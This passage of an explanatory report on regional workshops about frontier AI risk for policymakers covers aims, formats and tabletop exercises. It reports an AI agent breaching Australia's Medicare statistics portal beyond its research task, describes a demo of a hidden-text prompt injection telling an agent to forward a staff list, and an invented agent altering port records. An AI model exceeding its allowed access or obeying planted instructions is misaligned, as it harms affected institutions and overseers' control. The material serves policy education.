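# Regional workshops on frontier AI risk for policymakers: aims, consensus building and evidence of effect

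## What is a regional workshop on frontier AI risk?

A regional workshop on frontier AI risk is a meeting where officials from several countries in one region learn about the dangers of the most capable AI systems and look for responses their governments could share. It lasts hours or days, or runs as a short series. "Officials" here means civil servants, regulators, diplomats, legislators and ministers. Governments, UN bodies, universities and non-profit groups organise these meetings. There is little direct evidence of what the meetings change, so much of the case for or against them has to rest on experiments on officials and evaluations of older programmes in other fields.

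### Three terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable models of the day, such as the newest version of ChatGPT or a rival assistant. Which systems qualify therefore changes over time. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which might have counted as frontier AI when it was released in 2022 but is now commonplace. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with a mostly Chinese writing group, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. It includes AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, with little human intervention. Including agents matters for officials because an agent can cause harm through its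 own actions, not only by giving someone bad advice as a chatbot can.

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that finds security flaws in a shopkeeper's website can help her fix them or help a thief exploit them. In late October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, governments and companies were rushing to repair critical flaws found using an OpenAI model in a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The same search could have led to attacks if criminals had run it.

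Capacity building means making people and institutions better able to do a task, in this case to understand and govern AI risk. An office fire drill, for example, teaches staff which door to use and whom to call, without training them as firefighters.

### The risks on the agenda

Workshops mostly cover three groups of risk. The first is misuse, above all in biology and cyber attack. A model that can tell a vaccine laboratory how to grow a virus can also tell someone who intends harm, and a model that writes good code can write code to break into computer systems. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, reported that AI had let attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster over the past year. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in that time, 80% more than the year before, although The Straits Times gives no figure for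 how many involved AI.

The second group of risks is loss of control, in which a system pursues its task in ways that its operators did not intend and, in the worst case, cannot stop. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions. Chua and colleagues class the extreme form as "catastrophic" risk, meaning events of low probability and very high impact, up to the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

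Another risk is wider social harm, such as lost jobs, false information and tension between communities, and this harm can vary considerably between countries. Displaced workers are a bigger worry in the Philippines than in neighbouring countries because so many jobs there are in outsourced business services.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh instead divide frontier AI risk into five areas. They judge that crime, false information and failures of critical systems have already done considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Participants disagree about which risks deserve the most time.

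### Exposure without building anything: the Medicare portal

Countries with no frontier developer have reason not to wait, because an AI agent with an internet connection can reach a server in any country. Australia, which has no frontier developer, learned this in 2026. Development is concentrated in two countries. A co-chair told a UN meeting in July 2026 that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13 (the figures come from a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*).

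Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally had the job of researching public spending on medicine. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers fetch aggregate figures on the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file and read it back. (In California it was still 18 June, which probably explains the earlier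 date in other reports.)

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names from an ageing standalone system, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The delays are the more instructive part of the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, using an inbox for security tips from the public. The message sat there for a day and a half. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government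 had launched earlier that year, both heard on 19 September. A member of the responsible minister's staff had texted the agency's security chief that Saturday to ask whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email to Canberra (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told parliament that they could choose whether to give such notice (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government has since announced an AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting of such incidents, with legislation to follow in 2027. It remains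 unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law (Associated Press, in Daily Excelsior, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

Australia was exposed because it had an old website open to the internet, not because of its place in the AI industry. The government's own security guidance, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, warns that frontier AI raises the risk from such legacy systems. Australia also depended on a foreign company to decide when to call, and its officials had no settled route for the message. A workshop cannot restrain an agent in California, but it could plausibly help officials work out how to route such messages and what the law should require of the sender. This argument rests on a single incident, and there is no evidence that a workshop would have saved Australia any of those days.

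Australia is also better placed than most countries. Services Australia runs a cyber security centre around the clock and could call on a national intelligence agency. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public information on 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI risk and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Their report does not present the sample as representative of the world.

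### The 118 countries

The obvious way for a government to address risk created by companies abroad is to join the international discussions that set rules for them, but many governments do not. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 7 July 2026, the Costa Rican co-chair of a session on safety said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, "are not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance. She attributed the figure to "the preliminary scientific assessment", apparently the report that the UN's scientific panel on AI had presented the day before.

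The number almost certainly comes from an earlier source, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, published in September 2024. The advisory body checked which states were party to each of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

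The figure is therefore firmer and narrower than it sounds in a speech, because it is based only on membership in seven selected initiatives. None of the seven was African or Southeast Asian, so a government could be active in its own region and still be counted among the 118. The description "not meaningfully engaged" was added later. Participation has also changed since 2024. Another co-chair of the same session said 170 countries attended the Global Dialogue. Attendance is a weak form of influence, though. The session's first panel had five speakers and 25 minutes, and the moderator limited each answer to three minutes.

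The General Assembly took up the underlying problem before the advisory body reported, adopting resolution 78/311 on international cooperation in AI capacity building on 1 July 2024. China proposed the resolution, which was adopted without a vote. It calls for helping developing countries share in the technology and its governance. Organisers can cite it as a mandate, but it does not oblige any government to fund or attend a workshop.

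### Why the region

A regional workshop is larger than a meeting within a single ministry and smaller than a conference of 170 delegations. The usual arguments for this scale, which vary in strength, are that neighbouring countries share languages and threats, that small ministries can pool their limited expertise, and that a regional body already exists to take the results further.

Shared language is the weakest general argument for regional workshops. It holds for much of Latin America, where one set of materials in Spanish will serve many delegations, but not for Southeast Asia, where Khmer, Lao and Burmese are separate national languages. All three languages have a shortage of digital text, which makes it harder to build AI assistants in them, as Chua and colleagues note. The Costa Rican co-chair said in Geneva that models also often behave less safely in languages with little digital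 data. Cambodian and Lao officials could therefore usefully compare how a model behaves in Khmer and in Lao, even if they have to hold the discussion in English.

Shared threats are a better reason to hold these workshops regionally. Chua and colleagues list poor cybersecurity, missing data and a lack of trained people as problems across the region, and AI-generated fraud and disinformation easily cross borders.

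Pooling expertise is the strongest argument for a regional workshop, because capacity within a region can be so uneven. By mid-2025 Singapore had a government body devoted to AI policy and an internationally known research centre on AI governance. An index of responsible AI ranked it eleventh in the world, with Laos and Myanmar in the bottom 15%. Laos, Myanmar, Brunei, Cambodia and Timor-Leste had not yet published a national AI strategy. Timor-Leste was still building basic infrastructure and Myanmar was in a civil war. A ministry in that position is unlikely to hire a specialist in AI agents, but its officials can spend two days with specialists from Singapore. What they learn may be hard to use at home, because advice from the best-equipped government in the region may depend on staff and money that the others lack.

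Regional bodies can take up a workshop's results. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has a Singapore-led working group on AI and has published voluntary guides to AI governance. The African Union, with 55 member states, released a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe that strategy as non-binding guidance that a binding regional instrument could later build on. A common regional text also gives outsiders a single document to compare with their own rules. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the Global Dialogue that Japan was working with ASEAN countries to compare the region's framework for advanced AI with the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, and that the two had far more similarities than gaps.

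The drawback is that ASEAN makes decisions by consensus. Vietnam approaches AI through data protection and cybersecurity, while Malaysia approaches it through economic growth. Chua and colleagues warn that such differences could lead to regional deadlock.

### What it is not

Several other kinds of meeting bring officials and AI together, and organisers sometimes use the same word for all of them.

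Training in AI tools is probably the most common kind of AI event for officials. Participants learn to have a chatbot summarise a file or draft a reply, and the training succeeds if they work faster afterwards. An official can be very good at this and still not know how to respond to a report that an AI agent has gained access to a government server. At a technical research meeting, specialists present new results to each other, for example on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Officials at a regional workshop hear about such results second-hand and spend their time discussing what a ministry could do about them.

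Formal negotiations have more authority than workshops. Delegates to a negotiation arrive with instructions and argue over wording because their governments will have to answer for the text. Workshop participants usually cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, and the meeting may produce only a chair's summary, an account of the discussion that participants have not formally endorsed. Participants can therefore speak more freely, but governments can also ignore the result without consequence.

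In practice, regional workshops are not always distinct from other kinds of event. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025. With more than 1,000 participants, they were closer to a public lecture series than to a working meeting, but every Southeast Asian country had a representative. The work produced ten policy recommendations, which Chua and colleagues present as their own analysis, not necessarily shared by the speakers or their organisations.

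## What do organisers want officials to do differently afterwards?

The recommendations that followed AI Safety Asia's roundtables are outputs, meaning things the events and their organisers produced. An outcome is a resulting change in what other people do, such as a ministry opening a desk for AI incidents because one of its staff attended. The purpose of a workshop is to bring about outcomes, although outputs are easier to count.

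Most organisers want several outcomes at once. The US-ASEAN Business Council's August 2025 workshop in Kuala Lumpur, supported by five technology companies, aimed to build capacity, get officials and companies talking, and promote more harmonised AI policy across the region, according to InDiplomacy's *USABC Workshop on ASEAN's AI Safety Ecosystem* (2025). An official could leave such a workshop much better informed without any two countries' policies becoming more alike.

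Across their statements, organisers give five aims for officials: to know the risks, to judge what developers tell them, to have someone to call in a crisis, to take practical steps at home, and to agree a common regional position for global talks. These statements don't show what officials did afterwards.

### Knowing the risks

The most modest aim is for officials to know more. In its report on two regional workshops on international law in cyberspace, held in Thailand and Fiji, the UN's disarmament research institute wrote of equipping states with "the knowledge and tools" they need (UNIDIR, 2025). One learning objective of AI Safety Asia's *Building national capacity*, a session for legislators, is to relate the technical language of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to safety risks. Participants also try "jailbreaking", or getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

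Suppose an official who has attended a workshop hears a colleague propose that an AI agent should update the pension records. If she asks what else the agent could change and who would notice, that is much better evidence that she learned something useful than a good mark in a quiz on the last afternoon.

What an official learns at a workshop may be out of date by the time she uses it. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety, were out of date as soon as they were published. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

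### Judging what developers claim

An official who knows that models sometimes misbehave may still not know whether to believe a company that says its model is safe. AI Safety Asia (2026) wants governments to "insist on demonstrable safety", as they do for aircraft and medicines, rather than accept disclaimers. In an interview republished by BIIA, a business information association, Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that civil servants need to understand when to trust an AI system and when to challenge it.

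One sign of success would be officials questioning companies' safety claims. For example, if a company offered a health ministry a chatbot for patients and reported that it had passed its safety tests, an official would write back to ask who ran the tests, in which languages, and what the model failed. The official would have good reason to ask about languages. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) note in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu.

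A workshop can teach officials which questions to ask, but they will often have to judge the answers without an agreed standard. In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists to look for consensus on safety testing. The two organisations warned in their readout, which participants did not endorse as a whole, that formal testing standards "may be premature". Teo was still asking for better testing tools in 2026, and said that without them companies had no very practical way to give assurance.

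### Having someone to call

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compared AI safety to earthquake preparation and said that what matters is whether people have run the drills and "the neighbours knew how to reach each other" (Tang (2026)). AI Safety Asia likewise wants regulators to trust each other enough to "pick up the phone" and compare what they know before a situation escalates. One of its scenarios is a faked video that damages relations between two countries before anyone has verified it. Another is an automated system that causes trouble in one country, while the company behind it operates it in a second and hosts it in a third.

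This aim is met if, during a real incident, an official calls her counterpart in a neighbouring country within hours and he shares what he knows. That can happen only if he is still in the job and has permission to talk. Personal contacts made at a workshop are lost when officials change jobs, so a list of duty numbers that someone updates and tests twice a year would probably last longer.

The most useful contact may also be in the official's own government. During the Medicare breach, the agency's security chief had not involved his own government's AI Safety Institute. In April 2026, UNIDIR ran a five-day training in Malaysia to help the country's agencies cooperate better, using table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident (UNIDIR, 2026). That was a national event on cybersecurity, but agencies need to cooperate on AI too.

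### Taking steps at home

At a workshop in Hangzhou, China, in May 2026, Junhua Li, who heads the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, said he hoped officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific would "bridge the gap between AI governance and practical implementation" (United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*). The OECD similarly described a workshop in Bangkok as turning international guidance into "practical, locally tailored measures" (OECD's *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*).

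Neither phrase names a particular step. Two obvious steps would be making one office responsible for AI safety and setting up incident reporting. Chua and colleagues think a central office could help countries that are just starting, but do not consider it necessary. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told the New Delhi panel that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most critical infrastructure to build for frontier AI safety. He wants companies to be able to report in good faith without being penalised for it.

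The visible sign of success would be a signed instruction stating which office receives reports, who must send them and how quickly. Organisers usually hope that an official who now knows what to do also has the power to do it, which is probably the weakest assumption behind any of the five aims. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned on the same panel that the best rules are "just strong on paper" without an agency able to enforce them.

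### Agreeing a common position

Chua and colleagues recommend that ASEAN develop a common position on frontier and catastrophic risk, partly so that small governments can share the work of following the subject and spend their own staff time on more immediate problems. Kraprayoon adds that companies and larger powers can more easily ignore one country than a bloc with a large shared market. For Africa, Wiaterek and colleagues want a working group of experts to draft a unified stance and represent the Africa AI Council, a new continental body, in international forums.

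If a workshop succeeded, several delegations from the region would make the same specific request at the next global meeting, for example that developers notify an affected government within 24 hours of discovering a breach. They would keep making it even if a larger country offered one of them a separate deal.

This aim depends on governments caring enough about the same issue. In a survey conducted alongside AI Safety Asia's roundtables, close to 70% of participants preferred governments to focus on societal risks rather than catastrophic ones. A common position on catastrophic risk would therefore address what most of them saw as the lower priority. As a fallback, Chua and colleagues suggest "ASEAN Minus X", a rule from the bloc's economic cooperation that lets two or more willing members go ahead without the rest. This would avoid a deadlock, but the resulting position would not represent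 the whole region.

### From invitation to adopted policy

Few organisers publish a theory of change, the chain of steps by which they expect a workshop to lead to a policy result. AI Safety Asia published a partial one in a funding proposal for its events around the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, posted on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors. It planned a ministerial-level session, two or three closed-door calls with interested governments afterwards, and a private memo of two to four pages, sent to everyone who attended within ten business days. It hoped these would lead to small pilots or working groups "with named leads". The plan sensibly covers the weeks after the event in more detail than the event itself, but its steps end well before any government adopts a policy.

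A complete chain might look like this for a government that has no system for reporting AI incidents:

1. The organiser asks the digital ministry to send the person who would write the reporting rule. *The ministry sends whoever is free that week, or whoever is due a trip.*
2. She learns how other governments collect reports and drafts two pages for her own. *She hears lectures for two days and goes home with slides.*
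3. She briefs her director, who agrees to take it on. *She returns to a full inbox, and the draft waits.*
4. The director finds staff and money. *No budget follows, so one person runs the scheme in spare hours.*
5. The health ministry, the central bank and the police comment on the draft. *This takes months, and in the meantime she rotates to the fisheries department.*
6. The minister takes the rule to cabinet. *The minister has a flood to deal with, or an election, or a data centre to open.*
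7. The government adopts the rule, and the office receives its first report. *Nobody has told the hospitals that the office exists.*

The minister's other priorities fit a regional pattern. Chua and colleagues observe that Southeast Asian governments tend to place AI policy inside wider plans for the digital economy, where the gains look more certain than the risks, and safety "takes a backseat". An official may also change jobs before the work is finished. According to Wiaterek and colleagues, recent recommendations for building national AI governance in Africa have timelines of 12 or even 24 months and beyond.

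As an invented example, if each of the seven steps has an 80% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If the chance of getting a budget is only 20%, the overall chance drops to about 5%, and perfect teaching at step 2 would raise it to less than 7%. Real steps are not independent, since a keen minister makes a budget much more likely, but organisers may still gain more from finding out beforehand whether a ministry has money and a willing minister than from improving the lectures.

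### Who gets the seat

The Hangzhou workshop was invitation-only and had around 20 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*. The African Union alone has more than twice that many member states, so most governments in the two regions could not have sent anyone. With so few places, an organiser has to decide which of the five aims matters most, because different aims need different participants.

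Teaching suits junior specialists, who will do the detailed work later and can more easily set aside the time. Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026), from a Dutch institute of international relations, describes a four-day online course in which groups of participants analysed the most pressing AI risks to their own institutions. Few ministers would attend such a course, but a junior analyst cannot promise that her country will open an office or support a regional text.

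Organisers who want commitments need senior officials, who come for less time and expect to talk rather than study. In May 2025, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations held a closed-door roundtable on AI safety in Singapore, and the minister who chaired it published her own summary the same day (MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025)). Organisers who want to establish crisis contacts need the duty officers who will answer the calls.

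Inviting one senior and one junior official from each government would help with several of the aims, but it would limit a 20-seat workshop to ten governments. Time is just as scarce, and an hour spent on how models work leaves less time to agree on what to ask of their developers.

### Single events or lasting institutions

Okolo and Raji argue that governments should go beyond traditional training and build a system of local expertise, with policy research centres at universities, fellowships for officials and students, and think tanks. An official who meets a new problem six months after a workshop needs someone nearby to ask. Workshops can also teach only what has been researched. Wiaterek and colleagues point out that African governments lack research on how AI risks would appear in their own countries, and propose a permanent regional task force to do that work.

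One such institution, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, opened at the University of Cape Town in November 2025 with Canadian and British public money (AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025)). The university plans fellowships, degree courses and an AI diplomacy curriculum for African policymakers. Advocates of permanent bodies still want meetings. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, for example, proposes both an African AI Safety Institute and a yearly forum at African Union level.

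AI Safety Asia, which runs events itself, also holds that "durable infrastructure outperforms isolated interventions". This is plausible, but neither it nor the other advocates compare countries that had durable infrastructure with countries that had only isolated interventions. Institutions fail too. Chua and colleagues describe programmes to develop AI talent as often discussed and rarely carried out, with low wages among the obstacles. Because they worry about bureaucracy, they suggest that their proposed ASEAN task force could close or merge into an existing group after a review, unless members agree to renew it. Regional bodies can also depend on one enthusiastic government. Malaysia set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025, and Tech for Good Institute's *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* urges it to keep up the momentum now that its term as chair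 has ended.

A research centre also takes years to staff, and a ministry with an exposed server cannot wait for it. A two-day workshop suits smaller tasks, provided that someone at home is waiting for the result. Officials can exchange duty phone numbers and test them, and find out whether their governments agree on enough to make a standing body worth paying for. They can also adapt existing texts instead of starting from nothing, as Brunei did when it drew on ASEAN and British documents for its own guidelines on cybersecurity and AI.

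## What happens at such a workshop?

Participants spend much of a workshop listening. In April 2024 the US State Department, Vietnam's science ministry and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a three-day workshop in Ho Chi Minh City. It was part of AI Connect II, a programme to help low- and middle-income countries take part in global talks on AI policy. An American consul and a Vietnamese deputy minister gave keynote speeches, and panels discussed ASEAN's guide to AI governance and what countries could do with open models. Participants also described their own projects, including software that detects cancer and diabetes, and visited a university to see its AI programmes and meet students. The Atlantic Council counted 44 participants from 14 countries, while BizHub's *US Government hosts regional AI workshop in HCM City* gives the number of countries as 15.

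Other events were larger or more specialised. A China-ASEAN programme in Kuala Lumpur drew over 100 people in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China-ASEAN experts discuss frontier AI development, governance* (2026). It moved from a hotel to a university campus on its second day (The Star, *Advancing AI partnerships*). UNIDIR and Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency ran a workshop on AI and cybersecurity in Putrajaya, Malaysia, from 24 to 26 November 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026).

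| Event | Organisers | Length | Participants | Content | Product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtables on Southeast Asia, September 2024 to March 2025 | AI Safety Asia | Six sessions | 29 panellists, up to a former minister; over 1,000 participants in all | Catastrophic and wider risks | Report with ten recommendations | Chua and colleagues |
| Safety testing workshop, Singapore, December 2024 | Concordia AI, AI Verify Foundation | One day | Over 20 researchers and professionals | Finding, testing and reducing AI risks | Readout without participants' endorsement | Concordia AI |
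| AI Connect II, Ho Chi Minh City, April 2024 | US State Department, Atlantic Council, Vietnam's science ministry | Three days | 44 officials, academics and business people | General governance, AI projects | No joint text reported | Atlantic Council, BizHub |
| Hangzhou workshop, May 2026 | UN DESA, with the Chinese government | Five-day study tour | About 20 places for senior officials | Adoption, general governance | Better national strategies, as an aim | Digital Watch |
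| China-ASEAN programme, Kuala Lumpur, January 2026 | Engineering bodies and two universities | Two days | Over 100 policymakers, academics and business people | Technical training, policy, industrial uses | No joint text reported | The Star, Xinhua |
| AI diplomacy course, December 2025 | Clingendael | Four days online | ASEAN officials and diplomats | Governance, disinformation, AI in diplomacy | Group analyses of risks at work | Clingendael |
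| Putrajaya workshop, November 2026 | UNIDIR, Malaysia's cyber agency | Three days | — | AI and cybersecurity | — | UNIDIR |

Chua and colleagues give the number of panellists as 29 in their methods appendix and "over 30" elsewhere. On either count, nearly all of the 1,000 participants were listeners, including students, researchers, people from industry and government staff.

### Frontier risk or adoption?

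The Singapore workshop on safety testing dealt most directly with frontier risk. Its participants discussed AI agents, biological design tools (AI systems that help design molecules such as proteins) and which test results should oblige a developer to add safeguards. AI Safety Asia's roundtables also covered frontier risk, under the title "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?", where "X" stands for "existential". The Putrajaya workshop was at least partly about frontier risk too, since cyber attack is one of the main ways to misuse a frontier model.

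The other four were mostly about adoption or general governance. The Hangzhou programme drew on China's experience of using AI to help small businesses and reduce poverty. Clingendael's course covered civil and military governance of AI and how diplomats could use it in their daily work. The China-ASEAN programme had "AI Frontier Technologies" in its title, though "frontier" seems to have meant new more than dangerous. Xinhua mentions security challenges, but The Star lists technical training in robotics, deep learning, reinforcement learning (training a system through trial and reward) and protecting the intellectual property in a model.

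The events that dealt most directly with frontier risk were often not the ones with the most officials. Concordia AI describes its participants as specialists in AI technology and policy. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*, another closed-door event in Singapore, covered safety protocols, testing standards and crisis response, and mainly aimed to improve coordination among the companies that build frontier models. The programme for senior officials in Hangzhou was about small businesses and national strategies. The ministers' roundtable on AI safety in Singapore in May 2025 was an exception. Even so, an official could attend several workshops with "AI governance" in the title without hearing how an AI agent gets into a government server. These examples come from the few events with written accounts, so they may not be representative.

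The host also affects what participants see. Officials in Hangzhou were due to visit Chinese institutions and hear from ministries, and the AI Connect workshop opened with an American diplomat speaking about cooperation with the United States. Neither is improper, but an official who has attended only one of these events has seen one large power's approach presented favourably.

### A typical two days

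A national workshop in Mexico City in October 2025 is a fair example of how these events usually run. According to GCSCC, a cybersecurity research centre at Oxford that helped run it, a Mexican and a British ambassador welcomed participants on the first day. The Organization of American States then led sessions on AI cyber risks in the region, and researchers presented their work. On the second day, the British embassy described the United Kingdom's cyber strategy, and participants tried out a prototype tool for judging how ready a country is for AI-related cyber risks. They discussed how the tool should apply to Mexico, from incident response to public awareness, and suggested improvements to it.

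A regional workshop on frontier risk would typically also start with a briefing of about an hour, in which a researcher explains what current models can do, how developers test them and what has already gone wrong. Describing one incident in full is probably more useful than listing twenty. The Medicare breach would be a good example because it takes little technical knowledge to follow and each delay happened at a particular organisation.

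A demonstration then lets officials watch a system fail. For example, the organiser might set up a mock ministry mailbox and ask an AI agent to summarise the morning's emails. One email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the staff list to an outside address. If the agent obeys, a director who plans to buy such an agent will see the problem without needing to know how models work. The demonstration proves only that the failure can happen, so the presenter should also say how many attempts it took and whether a newer model still does it.

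National presentations come next, and they can easily take up much of the afternoon, since ten delegations with ten minutes each need an hour and forty minutes. Organisers have good reason to include them because neighbouring countries often don't know what each other's ministries are doing. Showcasing national initiatives was one of the key objectives of the OECD's second workshop for Southeast Asia, held in March 2026 with Thailand's foreign ministry as co-host and support from Japan and Britain (OECD, 2026). But officials speaking in front of foreign colleagues and their own director will tend to describe a strategy and leave out the gaps.

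Chua and colleagues noticed that civil society panellists at the roundtables mostly analysed government policy and said little about what local groups were doing, possibly because officials were on the panel. Time was also divided unevenly, with Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each getting their own session while Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste shared one. Organisers might use the afternoon better by giving every delegation five minutes to answer the same narrow question, such as who would respond if a foreign company reported a breach at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

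Breakout groups give each person more time to speak. In a 45-minute discussion, an equal share is a little over two minutes among 20 people and nine minutes among five. Concordia AI's workshop moved from presentations to small groups on identifying risks, testing for them, reducing them and watching for new ones. Clingendael had groups work through the risks to their own institutions and the benefits of existing governance instruments, then look for practical steps they could take in their jobs. This task suits officials because they know their own offices better than the lecturer does.

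Finally, someone puts the groups' points on a screen and participants revise the wording. An hour is enough to produce a list of proposals or material for a chair's summary, but it is seldom enough to produce a text that governments would defend, because that requires bargaining and instructions from capitals.

Shorter events leave out most of this. For its ministerial session in New Delhi in February 2026, AI Safety Asia planned an opening, a keynote, three short talks, responses from several international guests and a closing speech by a senior official, all in 55 minutes. With at least eight speakers, that allowed less than seven minutes each on average, even without audience questions. At the end, governments could register interest in a follow-up call, and the detailed work was to happen in those calls. The budget for the session, calls and a memo was $60,000, half of it for staff and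 contractors.

### A tabletop exercise, message by message

In a tabletop exercise, participants receive news of an invented crisis in instalments and say what their offices would do at each stage, without using any real computer systems. This is harder than listening to a lecture on incident response, because they have to decide whom to call.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises of this kind, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed them. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, for large-scale cyber attacks. In the second round, an equally capable rival model appeared.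 It had few safeguards, and its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it. The government lost the leverage it had held over FlowGPT's developer.

These were national exercises. A regional one needs a crisis that crosses borders and teams grouped by country. In this invented example, 18 officials form teams for three neighbouring countries, Arvania, Belmora and Costara, and each official plays the job they hold at home. After every message, a team has 25 minutes to write on one sheet of paper what it will do, who will do it, and which law or rule allows it. The first message goes only to Arvania.

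> It is 09:10 on Monday, and Arvania's largest container port has closed its booking system. Overnight, someone used staff accounts to change 600 cargo records. Forty lorries are waiting at the gate, two of them carrying refrigerated medicines. The port's managers blame a software update.

The Arvania team has to decide whether this is a national incident or the port's own problem, and whether to warn its neighbours before it knows the cause. The other two teams are left with blank sheets if it does nothing. Declaring a national incident means someone has to take charge, and the transport ministry and the cyber agency may both think that is their job.

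> By 13:40 on Monday, engineers have traced the changes to an AI agent. A freight company in Belmora uses the agent, which runs on rented servers in Costara, to find earlier unloading slots. The company says it asked the agent only to cut waiting times. All three countries' ports use the same booking software, and there is no fix yet for its flaw.

Each team now has to decide what to share and what to stop. Arvania can give its neighbours details of the flaw so they can protect their ports, but a leak would help criminals. Belmora needs legal power to make a private company switch off its agent. Costara has to decide whether to preserve the server records for a foreign government that has so far asked only by telephone.

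> At 07:15 on Tuesday, an Arvanian news site reports that Belmora's government ordered the attack. The model's developer, based on another continent, says the agent has entered two more ports, but will name them only to a government that promises secrecy. Arvania's prime minister will speak on the radio at eight.

The teams have 25 minutes, representing 45 in the scenario, to decide what the prime minister should say about Belmora and whether to accept the developer's condition. Accepting might prevent them from warning a neighbour that its port is at risk. This is also the point to go through the responses that UNIDIR taught in Malaysia in April 2026, which include diplomatic engagement, retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling a diplomat) and countermeasures (normally unlawful acts that a state may take only in response to another state's wrongful act). The bad behaviour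 of a freight company's agent does not by itself show that Belmora's government acted wrongfully, so a team that chooses countermeasures has probably gone too far.

In the debrief, facilitators check the sheets for decisions with no name or legal power beside them. The participant whose office is concerned writes down each gap, with a date, as something to fix at home. In Thailand, a tabletop exercise that UNIDIR helped run in May 2025 produced a list of practical steps and then a national roadmap. The organisers designed a workshop in July 2026 around the resulting priorities, bringing together technical, legal and diplomatic staff (UNIDIR, 2026).

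The European exercises revealed gaps of this kind. Shamir and colleagues report that, without agreed triggers for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. Agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not tell which to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help. Participants were also unsure whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted partners or more widely, possibly including adversaries.

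Some of these findings depend heavily on how the scenario was written. Officials found it politically damaging to act against the developer, but the scenario had made the state its public backer and funder. A government with no AI company of its own, like most in Southeast Asia, would have the opposite problem, with no developer it could pressure. The slow debate over what counts as a crisis is harder to attribute to the scenario and came up in all three countries' discussions, so an organiser elsewhere could reasonably build the first message around it.

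Officials in an exercise between neighbours may also not want to show a foreign government which of their ports are badly defended, a difficulty the European exercises avoided. Invented countries help, because an official from a weak agency can say that "Arvania" has no duty officer without saying it about her own government.

### Discussing misuse without teaching it

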